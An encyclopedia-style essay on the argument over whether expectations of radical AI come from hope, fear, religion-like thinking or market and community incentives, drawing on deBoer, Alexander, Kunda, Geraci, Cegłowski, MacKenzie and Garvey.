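# Hype, Wishful Thinking and Over-Optimism About AI: How Critics and Proponents Argue

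## What the dispute is about

The dispute over hype and wishful thinking in artificial intelligence (AI) is about why some people expect machines to match or surpass human intelligence, and whether their reasons for wanting or fearing this affect how likely they are to be right. Critics attribute the expectation to hopes, fears, group loyalty and money. Proponents reply that their forecasts rest on arguments, that the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on the feelings of the person making it, and that sceptics have feelings and interests too. The dispute predates today's chatbots and also covers related hopes, such as ending ageing and copying a human mind into a computer.

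An exchange from the summer of 2025 covers most of the dispute. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the American essayist Freddie deBoer wrote about two commentators who expect AI to change human life profoundly, the blogger Scott Alexander and the political scientist Yascha Mounk. DeBoer thought Mounk's essay showed that "the desperate hunger for deliverance through AI is fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". In his view, such people really want release from commuting, student loans, illness and death. A pseudonymous writer answered him in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025* (2025), a thread on the discussion forum The Motte. The writer expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellect) to arrive eventually, though later than enthusiasts think, and was willing to grant deBoer's psychological account. Even if every enthusiast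 were too frightened of boredom and mortality to face the real world, the writer argued, that would not be evidence about whether any particular forecast will come true. The writer called deBoer's argument Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so.

The reply also acknowledged that deBoer had offered ordinary evidence besides the psychology. He had pointed out that chatbots invent facts and that the Human Genome Project changed daily life far less than experts had promised. Nobody in the exchange objected to that kind of argument. They disagreed about whether to go beyond arguing that a forecast is weak and also claim that it serves a psychological need.

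### Hype, wishful thinking and motivated reasoning

Critics use several terms, with different meanings, for what they think has gone wrong. *Hype* means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and spread because they attract attention, money or support. The people who make these claims need not believe them. DeBoer points out that companies now put "artificial intelligence" on toothbrushes and dog bowls. They would do so even if nobody in their marketing departments expected superhuman machines. *Wishful thinking* is an error of judgement in which a person sincerely believes something is more likely because they would like it to be true.

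*Motivated reasoning*, the broader term, means gathering and weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Later researchers still start from the account that the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She counted as a motive "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task", and distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer.

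Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive. In a study by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, participants judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to justify their beliefs to others gave less undue weight to what they learned first, but only if they knew they would have to before they saw the evidence. But wanting to be right doesn't always help. In another experiment, people who expected to explain themselves let irrelevant information moderate their predictions more than other participants did, apparently because they were thinking harder about all the information.

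According to Kunda, people with a directional goal, meaning they want to reach a particular conclusion, try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Their bias affects which memories and beliefs they use to build that case. A student who hopes to do well at university, for example, recalls past successes more readily than failures and may devise a theory about why people with his or her personality tend to succeed, all while feeling objective. But the search for support can fail, and people who meet strong arguments for an unwelcome conclusion often have to accept it.

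A motivated forecaster will normally have respectable-looking arguments, so offering arguments does not show that a forecast is free of wishful thinking. Critics who suspect wishful thinking still have to answer the arguments. Motive is also hard to establish from outside. Kunda recounts that psychologists in the 1970s criticized the early research for this reason. Participants who drew flattering conclusions might have found them more plausible because of what they already believed, not because they wished them to be true. Similarly, a programmer who expects machines to overtake people by 2030 may long for it, or may just have spent ten years watching software improve.

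Fear of AI is less straightforward to explain psychologically than hope. Hardly anyone wants AI to kill everybody, so a critic has to find something else that people gain from believing it will. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Gareth Watkins (2025) suggests that they gain meaning, because apocalyptic thinking gives life a plot. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. In his view, Yudkowsky was really writing "about and against death", though Watkins adds that he cannot say whether AI will one day kill us all. Another review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* in the online magazine The Argument, instead holds that the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is correct.

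### Transhumanism and the singularity

Much of the suspicion attaches to two ideas that long predate chatbots. *Transhumanism* is the view that technology can and should extend human life and abilities far beyond present limits. This combines a forecast with a moral judgement, and a person may accept either without the other. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the movement one of its best-known images in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where a robot surgeon replaces a living brain bit by bit with a computer simulation until the patient wakes up in a machine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought such ideas to a mass readership, and in a 2024 book he still treats death as a technical problem that biotechnology and microscopic robots will soon solve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, argued the case in academic journals.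 In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) describes a dream in which technology repairs the world, prolongs the body's life and frees the mind from the body, and suggests that readers may have met it through Moravec and Kurzweil or through their more recent successors.

The *singularity* is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people could. Those machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called this prospect the "singularity" in a widely read 1993 essay, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* made it famous. According to Popular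 Science's *The End Is A.I*, Vinge expected the event by 2023, or 2030 at the latest, while Kurzweil predicted that computers would match and exceed human intelligence in 2029. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then turned many readers' attention from the promise of such machines to the danger of losing control of them.

People use the word in different ways. Alexander's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* reports that the economist Robin Hanson uses it for an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Good's feedback loop might cause such a change, but so might something more ordinary.

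### Four claims that travel together

An aside in Alexander's article on embryo selection provoked deBoer in 2025. Alexander wondered whether people in 2070 would still be growing gradually older, getting type 2 diabetes and injecting insulin. Anyone who expects that they won't has to believe that medicine can halt ageing, that it will do so within about 45 years, and that the treatment will reach nearly everyone. Whether a world without ageing would be good is a separate question. Forecasts about AI combine the same four kinds of claim, called feasibility, timing, effect and value below.

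*Feasibility* is whether anyone can build the thing at all. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, broadly sympathises with scepticism about AI but thinks a responsible sceptic cannot assume that human abilities depend on a mysterious mechanism that no machine could reproduce. DeBoer insists more narrowly that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, do not reason. Even if true, this claim concerns only one way of building AI.

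Part of the dispute is about timing. The two bloggers, deBoer and Alexander, had already clashed over it in 2024, in an argument about both probability and motive. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer reasoned that human beings have existed for some 250,000 years and may last at least another 50,000, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within our own lifetimes of 100 years or so. He suggested that those who think otherwise should ask whether they have a "deep-seated need" to feel important. Alexander disputed the arithmetic. He replied that counting calendar years makes sense for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century, but that inventions cluster where economies and technology are growing. On a logarithmic scale, which compares proportional gains, something like 15 to 20% of all growth in history has come since deBoer's birth.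 Alexander therefore put the chance that history's most important invention to date falls within such a lifetime at about 15%. Because changes on the scale of farming or industry have happened twice, he doubled the figure to about 30%.

The doubling is imprecise because it measures how likely a lifetime was to include one of two past upheavals, which is not quite the chance of a third. The reply still undermines the original argument, because years are a poor unit to count and the answer depends almost entirely on what one counts.

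*Effect* is how far a technology changes society once it exists. deBoer is strongest and most insistent on this point. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, he observes that if indoor plumbing vanished tomorrow, nobody would have to write an essay explaining why it had mattered. He wants to see AI pass the same test before he hears more predictions. *Value* is whether the result would be good or catastrophic, and believers in powerful AI disagree fiercely about it. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks a self-improving machine would tend towards nuance and cooperation. Enthusiasts also use psychological diagnosis, as Goertzel does when he describes Yudkowsky and Soares as "possessed with the fear" of the alternative.

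A bet shows how evidence against one of the four can leave the others unaffected. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer's offer to bet Alexander that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, as measured by indicators such as unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality. A normal economy would be compatible with Alexander's forecasts in *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He gives only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of reaching that level. For AI to hold half of all knowledge work by February 2029, it would have to reach that level early and then spread quickly. Interpolating between his dates gives roughly a 30% chance that it arrives early enough. If the two events are independent, the chance of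 both is 7 or 8%, and however closely they are linked, it cannot exceed 25%.

DeBoer could lose his bet over a milder upheaval than that. But given Alexander's figures, a normal economy in early 2029 would not be very surprising, and it would barely weaken his belief that such machines are feasible or change his even odds on their arrival by 2034. It would also have little bearing on his separate estimate of a 20% chance that the first AIs able to overpower humanity would want to eliminate it. It would discredit a firm prediction of mass unemployment by 2028.

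Evidence for one claim also does little to support the others. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is strong evidence of what machines can do, and it counts against deBoer's description of their achievements as mostly "tricks", but it is very weak evidence about how soon hospitals and law firms will reorganise their work around them.

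### Over-optimism and the three positions

In this dispute, "over-optimism" means expecting too much too soon. West Coast Stat Views, a blog that has followed technology enthusiasts for nearly twenty years, argues in *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) that their optimism is about the speed and size of the coming change, which they may expect to be wonderful or catastrophic. David Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Though bleak, that forecast was wildly over-optimistic about what nanotechnology would be able to do by then. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* groups today's "boosters" and "doomers" together because both proclaim the technology's awesome power.

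The dispute has three sides. Some critics hold that belief in radical AI comes mainly from hope, fear of death and habits of thought inherited from religion. Others put less weight on individual psychology and hold that close-knit communities and excited markets inflate expectations, whatever the people in them privately wish. Proponents hold that their arguments should be answered on the merits and that sceptics have motives of their own. Shariatmadari remarks that "we have every incentive to disbelieve" in the prospect of extinction.

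They disagree more about some of the four claims than about others. Williams judges that the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale, not direction. The dispute therefore depends mostly on questions about the record. AI researchers have made failed predictions since the 1950s, and the two sides dispute whether those failures reveal a bias or only the difficulty of the subject. Other questions are whether people who want a technology expect it sooner than people who do not, whether enthusiasts or sceptics have been more accurate since 2022, and how other transhumanist hopes have turned out. The record cannot settle whether proof that a forecaster believes out of longing or dread should make anyone think it less likely that engineers can build the machine.

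## The view that belief in radical AI comes from hope, fear and religion

Critics have long mocked the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift the faithful from the earth before the final catastrophes. Ken MacLeod used an early version of the joke in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, and the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later used the phrase as a title. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, Doctorow admitted that he couldn't tell whether the singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one".

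People who compare belief in radical AI to religion may mean that the belief is false, that believers have no good grounds for it, or only that it does for them what religion does for others. Each claim needs different evidence.

### The wish to escape death

Kurzweil is open about his hopes. According to a New York Times profile quoted in John Horgan's Scientific American article *Singularity Schtick*, he "intends to live for hundreds of years" and to resurrect the dead, including his own father. Horgan, a science journalist, calls the Singularity movement a cult and the Singularity itself the "rapture of the geeks", and notes that Kurzweil also helped to found a company selling longevity supplements. The Times implied that the idea deserved respect because accomplished people believed it. Horgan replies that he knows accomplished Catholics and Buddhists too, and that their faith doesn't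 make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

Horgan argues from the science that Kurzweil's claims are false. Kurzweil had reasoned that the design of the brain must fit inside the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, a manageable amount. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper layers of complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome ten years after its first draft. That is a fair reason to doubt Kurzweil's timetable for copying a brain. It is a weaker argument against machine intelligence in general, since the engineers who built today's language models did not copy a brain.

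Horgan also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed any of it or was just selling books, lectures and supplements. This suspicion conflicts with the first, because if Kurzweil doesn't believe what he says, he is producing hype, and grief for his father doesn't explain his claims.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a more careful case in a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). She drew on terror management theory, a school of psychology which holds that people have an instinct to survive but know they will die, and manage the resulting terror by believing in immortality and powerful protectors. Proudfoot suggested that belief in the singularity eases the same anxiety, with AI and neuroscience in place of revelation.

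Most of her chapter, though, is about whether the promised immortality makes sense. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern of information, so a computer running the pattern of your brain would be you. Proudfoot asks what happens if someone makes two copies after your death. If each copy is you, by ordinary logic the copies are the same person, even if one lives online and the other inhabits a robot near a distant star. Making only one copy would avoid the situation without removing the contradiction, and Moravec recommends many backups anyway. Upgrades raise a similar problem. If you are a pattern, changing the pattern replaces you with somebody else, so an immortal could not learn anything without ceasing to exist.

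Proudfoot also tried to rescue the theory with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. It might then be 0.7 true that you and your upgraded copy are the same person, and the contradictions would disappear. But believers would have to explain what it means to survive to degree 0.7. They would also have to answer an argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans. A is definitely identical to A, so if B is only indefinitely identical to A, then B differs from A in at least one respect and is therefore not A.

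She found something close to religious faith in how Kurzweil handles such problems. He concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would be "nonetheless not me", which contradicts the pattern theory, but he keeps the theory. This may be faith, but philosophers and scientists often keep a theory with known puzzles when they think the alternatives are worse. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist who replied to her, shared her suspicion of the religious parallel but dismissed the puzzles about identity as "analytic nitpicking" that makes no practical difference.

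Proudfoot argues that faith in software immortality is unjustified and works like a religion. She says that the comfort this faith offers does not make the singularity hypothesis false. Her objections also concern whether a person could survive as software, not how intelligent machines could become, so a machine could still be more intelligent than Kurzweil even if no copy of him would be him.

### An old story about the end of the world

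Fear of death might explain why someone hopes for a longer life. It doesn't explain why the hope so often comes with a sudden break in history, a new world and an awakened universe. Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traced this combination to Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses "Apocalyptic AI" for the popular science of Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others who promise immortality through uploading. He finds these parallels:

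| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit learning and memory, then die |
| What guarantees the change | God's plan | Evolution and accelerating technology |
| When it comes | Soon | Soon |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | A robot, and eventually only software |
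| The dead | Rise again | Return as detailed simulations |

The combination of technical forecasts with a promise that the dead will return is the best evidence for the religious account. An engineer who extrapolates the speed of computer chips might well conclude that machines will become very capable, but nothing in the extrapolation implies that the dead will return. If writers who reject God keep adding that promise to their forecasts, an inherited religious story is a reasonable explanation. Some people drawn to these ideas also are or were religious themselves. In *God in the Machine*, Meghan O'Gieblyn (2017) recalls first reading Kurzweil a few years after she dropped out of Bible school and stopped believing in God. Heylighen describes Frank Tipler, a physicist who predicts that future computers will resurrect everyone, as a devout Catholic.

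Critics often add that the singularity, like some religions, has an elect, the few who understand what is coming. Geraci's closest example is Singularity University, a school that Kurzweil co-founded to prepare future leaders. Its first graduate programme had more than 1,200 applicants for 40 places. The likeness to religion is weaker here, because Moravec expects later machines to replay the whole human past, including both saints and sinners, without a Last Judgement to separate them.

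Geraci uses a comparison with Japan to argue that culture shapes what people expect of robots. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese writers could therefore treat robots as part of a sacred world without promising that people would escape into such a world. This supports Geraci's claim about the stories people tell. But he did not measure how many people in either country expect machines to match human intelligence, so the comparison can't show that the expectation itself is Christian.

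He does not claim to have refuted the forecasts. He thinks the promises deserve attention because they influence research funding and public debate "whether or not they are plausible". He claims that they have a religious origin and serve religious purposes, such as giving people a sense of transcendence and a community. In a later essay, Geraci and Robinson argue that even scientists and engineers do religious work when they advocate a future of immortal uploaded minds. Beth Singler, who also studies religion, finds a similar tension in communities that set out to perfect human rationality, because they deride religion but return to its stories.

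Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord went further and argued that believers have no rational grounds at all. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an abstract published in 2011, they consider momentous propositions about things nobody has yet seen. They call anyone who believes such a proposition without a deductive argument or direct perception of the thing a fideist, someone who relies on faith alone. They argued that it is fideistic to believe the singularity will arrive within about a century, and called this belief, at best, "a religious view of the lowest order". When they expanded the argument into a chapter with Paul Bello, they added that the singularity might still happen, although they considered belief in it unjustified.

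Their standard is too strict for any forecast of something new. Nobody can perceive a future event directly or deduce it with certainty, yet engineers reasonably predict that a bridge they have designed will stand. Vinge made a similar point in reply, that planners who can't prove or test what is coming consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. A commenter in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that if the Bringsjords thought the singularity improbable, they should simply argue that, without bringing in fideism. The abstract did offer one piece of ordinary evidence, that a bright toddler could converse far better than any machine, but chatbots have since made that claim out of date.

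### The flattering importance of intelligence

In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked why the idea appeals so much to clever people. He gave the talk at a conference in Zagreb that October and published it on his site, Idle Words. He observed that many believers are extraordinarily intelligent and can win any argument, and he wondered whether something about such minds leaves them "vulnerable to religious conversion about AI risk".

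Part of his answer is that the belief makes their own work supremely important. In a passage that Boing Boing's *AI alarmism* (2016) reproduced, he says that anyone committed to superintelligence must rank AI research above malaria, war and global warming, because the fate of trillions of future beings depends on it. He contrasts this with the poverty he sees around him in California, which his own rich industry does nothing to relieve. A synopsis of the talk, copied by the blogger Tim Boucher, compares fantasies of superintelligence to other religious obsessions, which distract people from this life by focusing them on the next. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still quotes the talk's phrases "Religion 2.0" and "nerd Apocalypse".

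Cegłowski defends arguing from appearances. He imagines people in robes coming to your door and proving to your satisfaction that a UFO will arrive in two years. On the "inside view" you would examine their arguments and might have to accept them. On the "outside view" you would notice their robes and remote compound and conclude that they were a cult. Cegłowski says that a good talker can persuade him of anything, and for someone like that the outside view is a sensible protection. But it would also lead him to reject a strange claim that happened to be true.

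Cegłowski therefore also argued against the claims themselves. Several of his objections, like some of the psychologist Steven Pinker's, target the idea that intelligence decides everything. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s, and that the most brilliant person he ever met lay around playing video games. These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee influence or ambition, but they don't show that it gives little power over a whole species, since people decide where most cats live.

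He also objects that programmers can't even build a secure webcam, so they will hardly manage to write flawless ethics into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. This gives anyone who already expects such a machine more reason to fear it. Matthew Gray addressed the objections one by one in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

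Although Cegłowski jokes about the case for radical AI, he accepts that minds arise from ordinary physics and that intelligence can exceed the human level. He rejects the idea of a runaway machine that destroys humanity, and finds the arguments for it "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions". So his main claim is that the belief is unjustified, and he offers the comparison with religion as a further reason to distrust it.

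In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes a similar charge against some of the richest people in technology. He argues that no good evidence supports their plans for superintelligent machines, space colonies and digital immortality, and that these plans appeal to them because they promise to overcome every limit, including death. Becker's criticism is the broadest discussed here, since he also disputes the science behind the plans, considers them wildly implausible and often immoral, and says they disguise a hunger for power.

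### From hope to fear

Becker and Cegłowski both count people who dread AI among the believers. Watkins attributed the dread to a need for meaning, and other critics have proposed more worldly motives.

In *Trick or treat* (2024), a letter in his newsletter The Batch, the leading machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng listed several incentives to make frightening claims about AI. Companies that warn of extinction can push governments to burden their competitors with regulation. They can also impress investors by implying that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a great deal. Frightening claims attract attention easily, and they let companies and legislators present themselves as saviours. Businesses that help others comply with safety rules gain from having more rules.

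Ng then described how a moderate researcher might become an alarmist. The researcher makes a mild remark about danger, gets some praise or attention, and then makes a stronger remark. After a few such steps, the researcher feels obliged to stand by earlier statements, an effect psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

This explanation relies on ordinary social rewards, not a fear of death or a need for the end times. That makes it more plausible than a theory about hidden dread, but also less specific, because a sceptic who wins applause for mocking AI might harden in the same way. Ng acknowledged that any one person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most. A year earlier, in The Batch's *Feel the fear* (2023), he reported seeking out people who worried about extinction and asking them how it could happen. They mentioned a bioweapon made with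 AI's help, and an AI that wiped out humanity inadvertently.

Other writers have focused on the AI companies. Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls their warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison shows how odd the companies' behaviour is, but not whether AI is dangerous. Enthusiasts also use the diagnosis against people who fear extinction. According to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called their position "non-scientific" and warned that the regulation they wanted could create a cartel.

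Syed Mustafa Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, criticises Geraci for leaving out race and offers a much broader explanation. He connects the fear of AI to what he calls White Crisis, a recurrent alarm among white people when others challenge their dominance. He suggests that talk of existential risk may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving that dominance. His evidence includes a long history linking Christian apocalyptic thought to the Crusades and Columbus, and the fact that the people who hold these ideas about AI are mostly white, male and Western. But the same description fits much of Western engineering, including fields whose members predict no apocalypse, so it can't by itself explain why these people do.

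### Whether the explanation could be wrong

If the theory can explain hopeful believers by their longing, fearful ones by their need for meaning, and the rest by money or praise, then no believer could count as evidence against it. Geraci comes close to admitting this problem when he writes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots, but that we can see afterwards how the desire arose. An explanation that works only afterwards is easy to supply for almost any belief, including disbelief in AI.

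Each mechanism can be tested separately. If fear of death produces the belief, people who fear death more should expect uploading sooner than equally informed people who fear it less. Forecasters should also tend to predict that the breakthrough will come just before their own deaths, a pattern known as the Maes-Garreau law. If the belief comes from Christian stories of the apocalypse, it should be more common among people raised on those stories, after allowing for how much they know about computers. If people hold the belief because it flatters them, they should abandon it more readily when it stops making their work seem important. The critics discussed here cite texts, biographies and comparisons as evidence, but none reports a test of this kind.

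A defender of this view could also propose that strong emotion of any kind, whether hope or fear, makes a dramatic future seem likelier than a dull one. That would explain why the same communities produce both utopians and prophets of doom. The proposal could be tested by checking whether believers give too little weight to middling outcomes, such as an AI that changes many jobs but leaves the rest of life much as it was.

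Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, is hard to reconcile with the theory that people believe in radical AI in order to escape death. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and said that the systems' progress had changed his mind. According to The New Yorker, when asked about safeguards in 2024, he advised his audience to be 76 and added, "It's the first time I've seen anything that makes it good to be old." A man hoping for rescue from death would hardly be glad that he might die before the technology matures. Ng's account fits Hinton a little better, since his warnings brought him a great deal of attention, but the attention came after he had changed his mind. MIRI's *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that at the press conference for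 his Nobel Prize, he gave a reason that anyone can examine without knowing his feelings, which is that there are very few examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones.

Yudkowsky's history is more ambiguous. In the 1990s he longed for the singularity and wanted to hasten it. He later decided that a superhuman machine would probably be lethal and gave up that hope, but he kept his forecast of what such a machine could do. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he doubted that any law he could decree would delay AI for long. If his forecast had depended on hope, it should have weakened when he gave up the hope. A critic can reply that he still believed in an apocalypse and only changed his mind about how it would end. His belief also still makes work on AI the most important work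 in the world, so his case is better evidence against the charge of wishful thinking than against the charge that such beliefs flatter the people who hold them.

Reluctant believers do not prove that the belief is true. People can be sincerely and unhappily wrong.

Believers have also answered the religious comparison. A writer using the name Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, likens it to arguing that a car is a cheetah because both are fast. The writer sees the singularity as the opposite of religion, since its believers trust in human skill and not in a god. This is a reply to anyone who thinks the likeness settles the matter. Geraci can accept all of it, because the writers he studies are mostly atheists and his claim is that their story has religious origins.

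That claim needs evidence that the ideas came from religion, and the evidence is uneven. It is good for uploading and resurrection, since Moravec and Tipler use the word "resurrection" themselves. It is much weaker for the idea that machines could surpass people at intellectual work. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on immortality, a chosen few or a new body. Stories can also resemble each other because their subjects are similar. Any forecast of an enormous catastrophe will resemble Revelation in some respects, whether it concerns AI, an asteroid or nuclear war.

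Cegłowski's talk opens with such a forecast. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls this a legitimate concern and describes how the physicists worked out that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer, he says, because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable equations for machine intelligence, so believers and sceptics both rely more on judgement, which their hopes and fears can more easily influence.

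## The view that communities and markets inflate expectations

Other critics argue that people who are each behaving sensibly and honestly can together become more confident about AI than the evidence warrants. A scientist who wants a grant describes the best outcome the work might have, and a funder with a hundred applications to read remembers the boldest. Investors take cues from other investors, and researchers trust colleagues they know to be clever.

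### How a promise becomes an obligation

The fullest version of this account comes from the sociology of expectations, the study of how promises about a technology draw in money, people and policy and so shape what gets built. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the field in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a journal editorial that researchers still cite. Vicsek (2026) explains in *Disappointment or hype* that sociologists of expectations care less about whether hype is exaggerated than about its effects in the present, such as when people invest in a technology because they expect returns from it.

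The process starts when a researcher or company describes, often vaguely, what a technology might do. If the description attracts a funder, the researcher gets what sociologists call a protected space, meaning money and time to work before there is anything to sell. The funder then expects particular results, and the researcher hires people whose salaries depend on the next grant. Rival laboratories have to promise at least as much, or they may lose funding. By this stage, a researcher who says publicly that the goal is twenty years away puts colleagues' jobs at risk, and an investor who says so lowers the value of their own shares.

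Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe two ways expectations can develop. Sometimes repeated rounds of making promises and specifying them gradually close the gap between the vision and the work. In other cases expectations abruptly lose their power to attract and coordinate people, like a bubble bursting, and may later grow back in almost the same form. A broad label helps at the start. "Nanotechnology" covered research already under way in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry, though some of the scientists found the label limiting.

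A promise that attracts enough money can help make itself true. The usual example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers planned their research around the forecast because they assumed their rivals would too, and the doubling continued for decades. So a critic can't infer from this theory that a hyped technology will fail. If promises about AI have raised enormous sums for computers and researchers, they have presumably made success more likely. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe their approach as looking at the future instead of into it, and don't try to predict which promises will come true.

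### The certainty trough

Reporters who want to know where AI is heading usually ask the people who make it. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, found that confidence in a technology doesn't simply rise with knowledge of it. The people who build and test a system have many doubts because they know how much guesswork goes into each result. People who oppose the system or favour a rival one also have doubts. Committed users and managers, who rely on results that others have produced, are the least uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, they sit in a trough between two peaks.

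Brown and Michael looked for this pattern in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people, which had once seemed close to solving the donor shortage. A biotechnology researcher told them that stem cells would run into the same "brick walls", and that "the pressure is to hype" because scientists needed money. People further from the laboratory, such as potential users of the treatments, also remembered the disappointment over animal organs but were more willing to believe that stem cells would be different.

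Scientists who start companies don't fit this pattern, because they may be cautious in the laboratory and certain in front of investors. Brown and Michael see no contradiction, since the same person has two roles, and in the second is a user of the knowledge produced in the first. They worry more that an entrepreneur can profit immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public officials bear most of the loss if a treatment fails years later.

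The heads of AI companies have both roles too, so their public confidence is poor evidence of what their engineers think. Evidence about users is more mixed. Joe Wilkins's *The More Scientists Work With AI, the Less They Trust It* reports a survey by the academic publisher Wiley in which scientists expressed less trust in AI in 2025 than in 2024. Brown and Michael's interviews suggest an explanation, that the trough narrows as users run into problems themselves.

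Some of the people closest to the work, however, are among the most alarmed by it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%, according to Prospect. MacKenzie's trough concerns confidence that a technology does what its makers intend, and Hubinger has grave doubts about that, as the theory predicts. But his estimate also requires AI to become extraordinarily powerful, and the trough doesn't explain why someone so close to the work would think that likely if it isn't.

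### Promises and threats in the history of AI

In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), Colin Garvey, who studies science and technology as social activities, applies a similar analysis to American AI between 1956 and 1996. He concludes that promises about AI were "rarely kept, and still absolutely essential to its funding".

Garvey's first case is a talk that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave in 1957 to a society of operations researchers with close ties to the military. They listed feats that computers would achieve within ten years, including winning the world chess championship. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that, as responsible scientists, they had a duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders to developments only a decade off. Garvey credits such statements with attracting the Defense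 Department's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which then funded AI generously for a decade.

The money then created pressure to promise more. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled "a web of increasing exaggeration". Researchers who had delivered much less than they promised felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. Eventually ARPA lost patience and cut their contracts, which led to the first AI winter.

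Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, raised money another way, by presenting Japan as a threat. In 1981 he gave a keynote speech in Tokyo praising the Fifth Generation project, a $500 million Japanese plan for advanced computing, and called for more international collaboration. Back home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense, warning of the danger the project posed. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan would use AI to become the world's dominant industrial power, and that the United States needed a large project of its own for national defence. The United States soon began a billion-dollar military computing programme, and Europe followed with one worth $1.5 billion. At a conference on the American programme, one participant already judged it a success, saying, "We've got the money." Garvey considers the Japanese threat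 empty because the project was basic research with no plans for commercial products.

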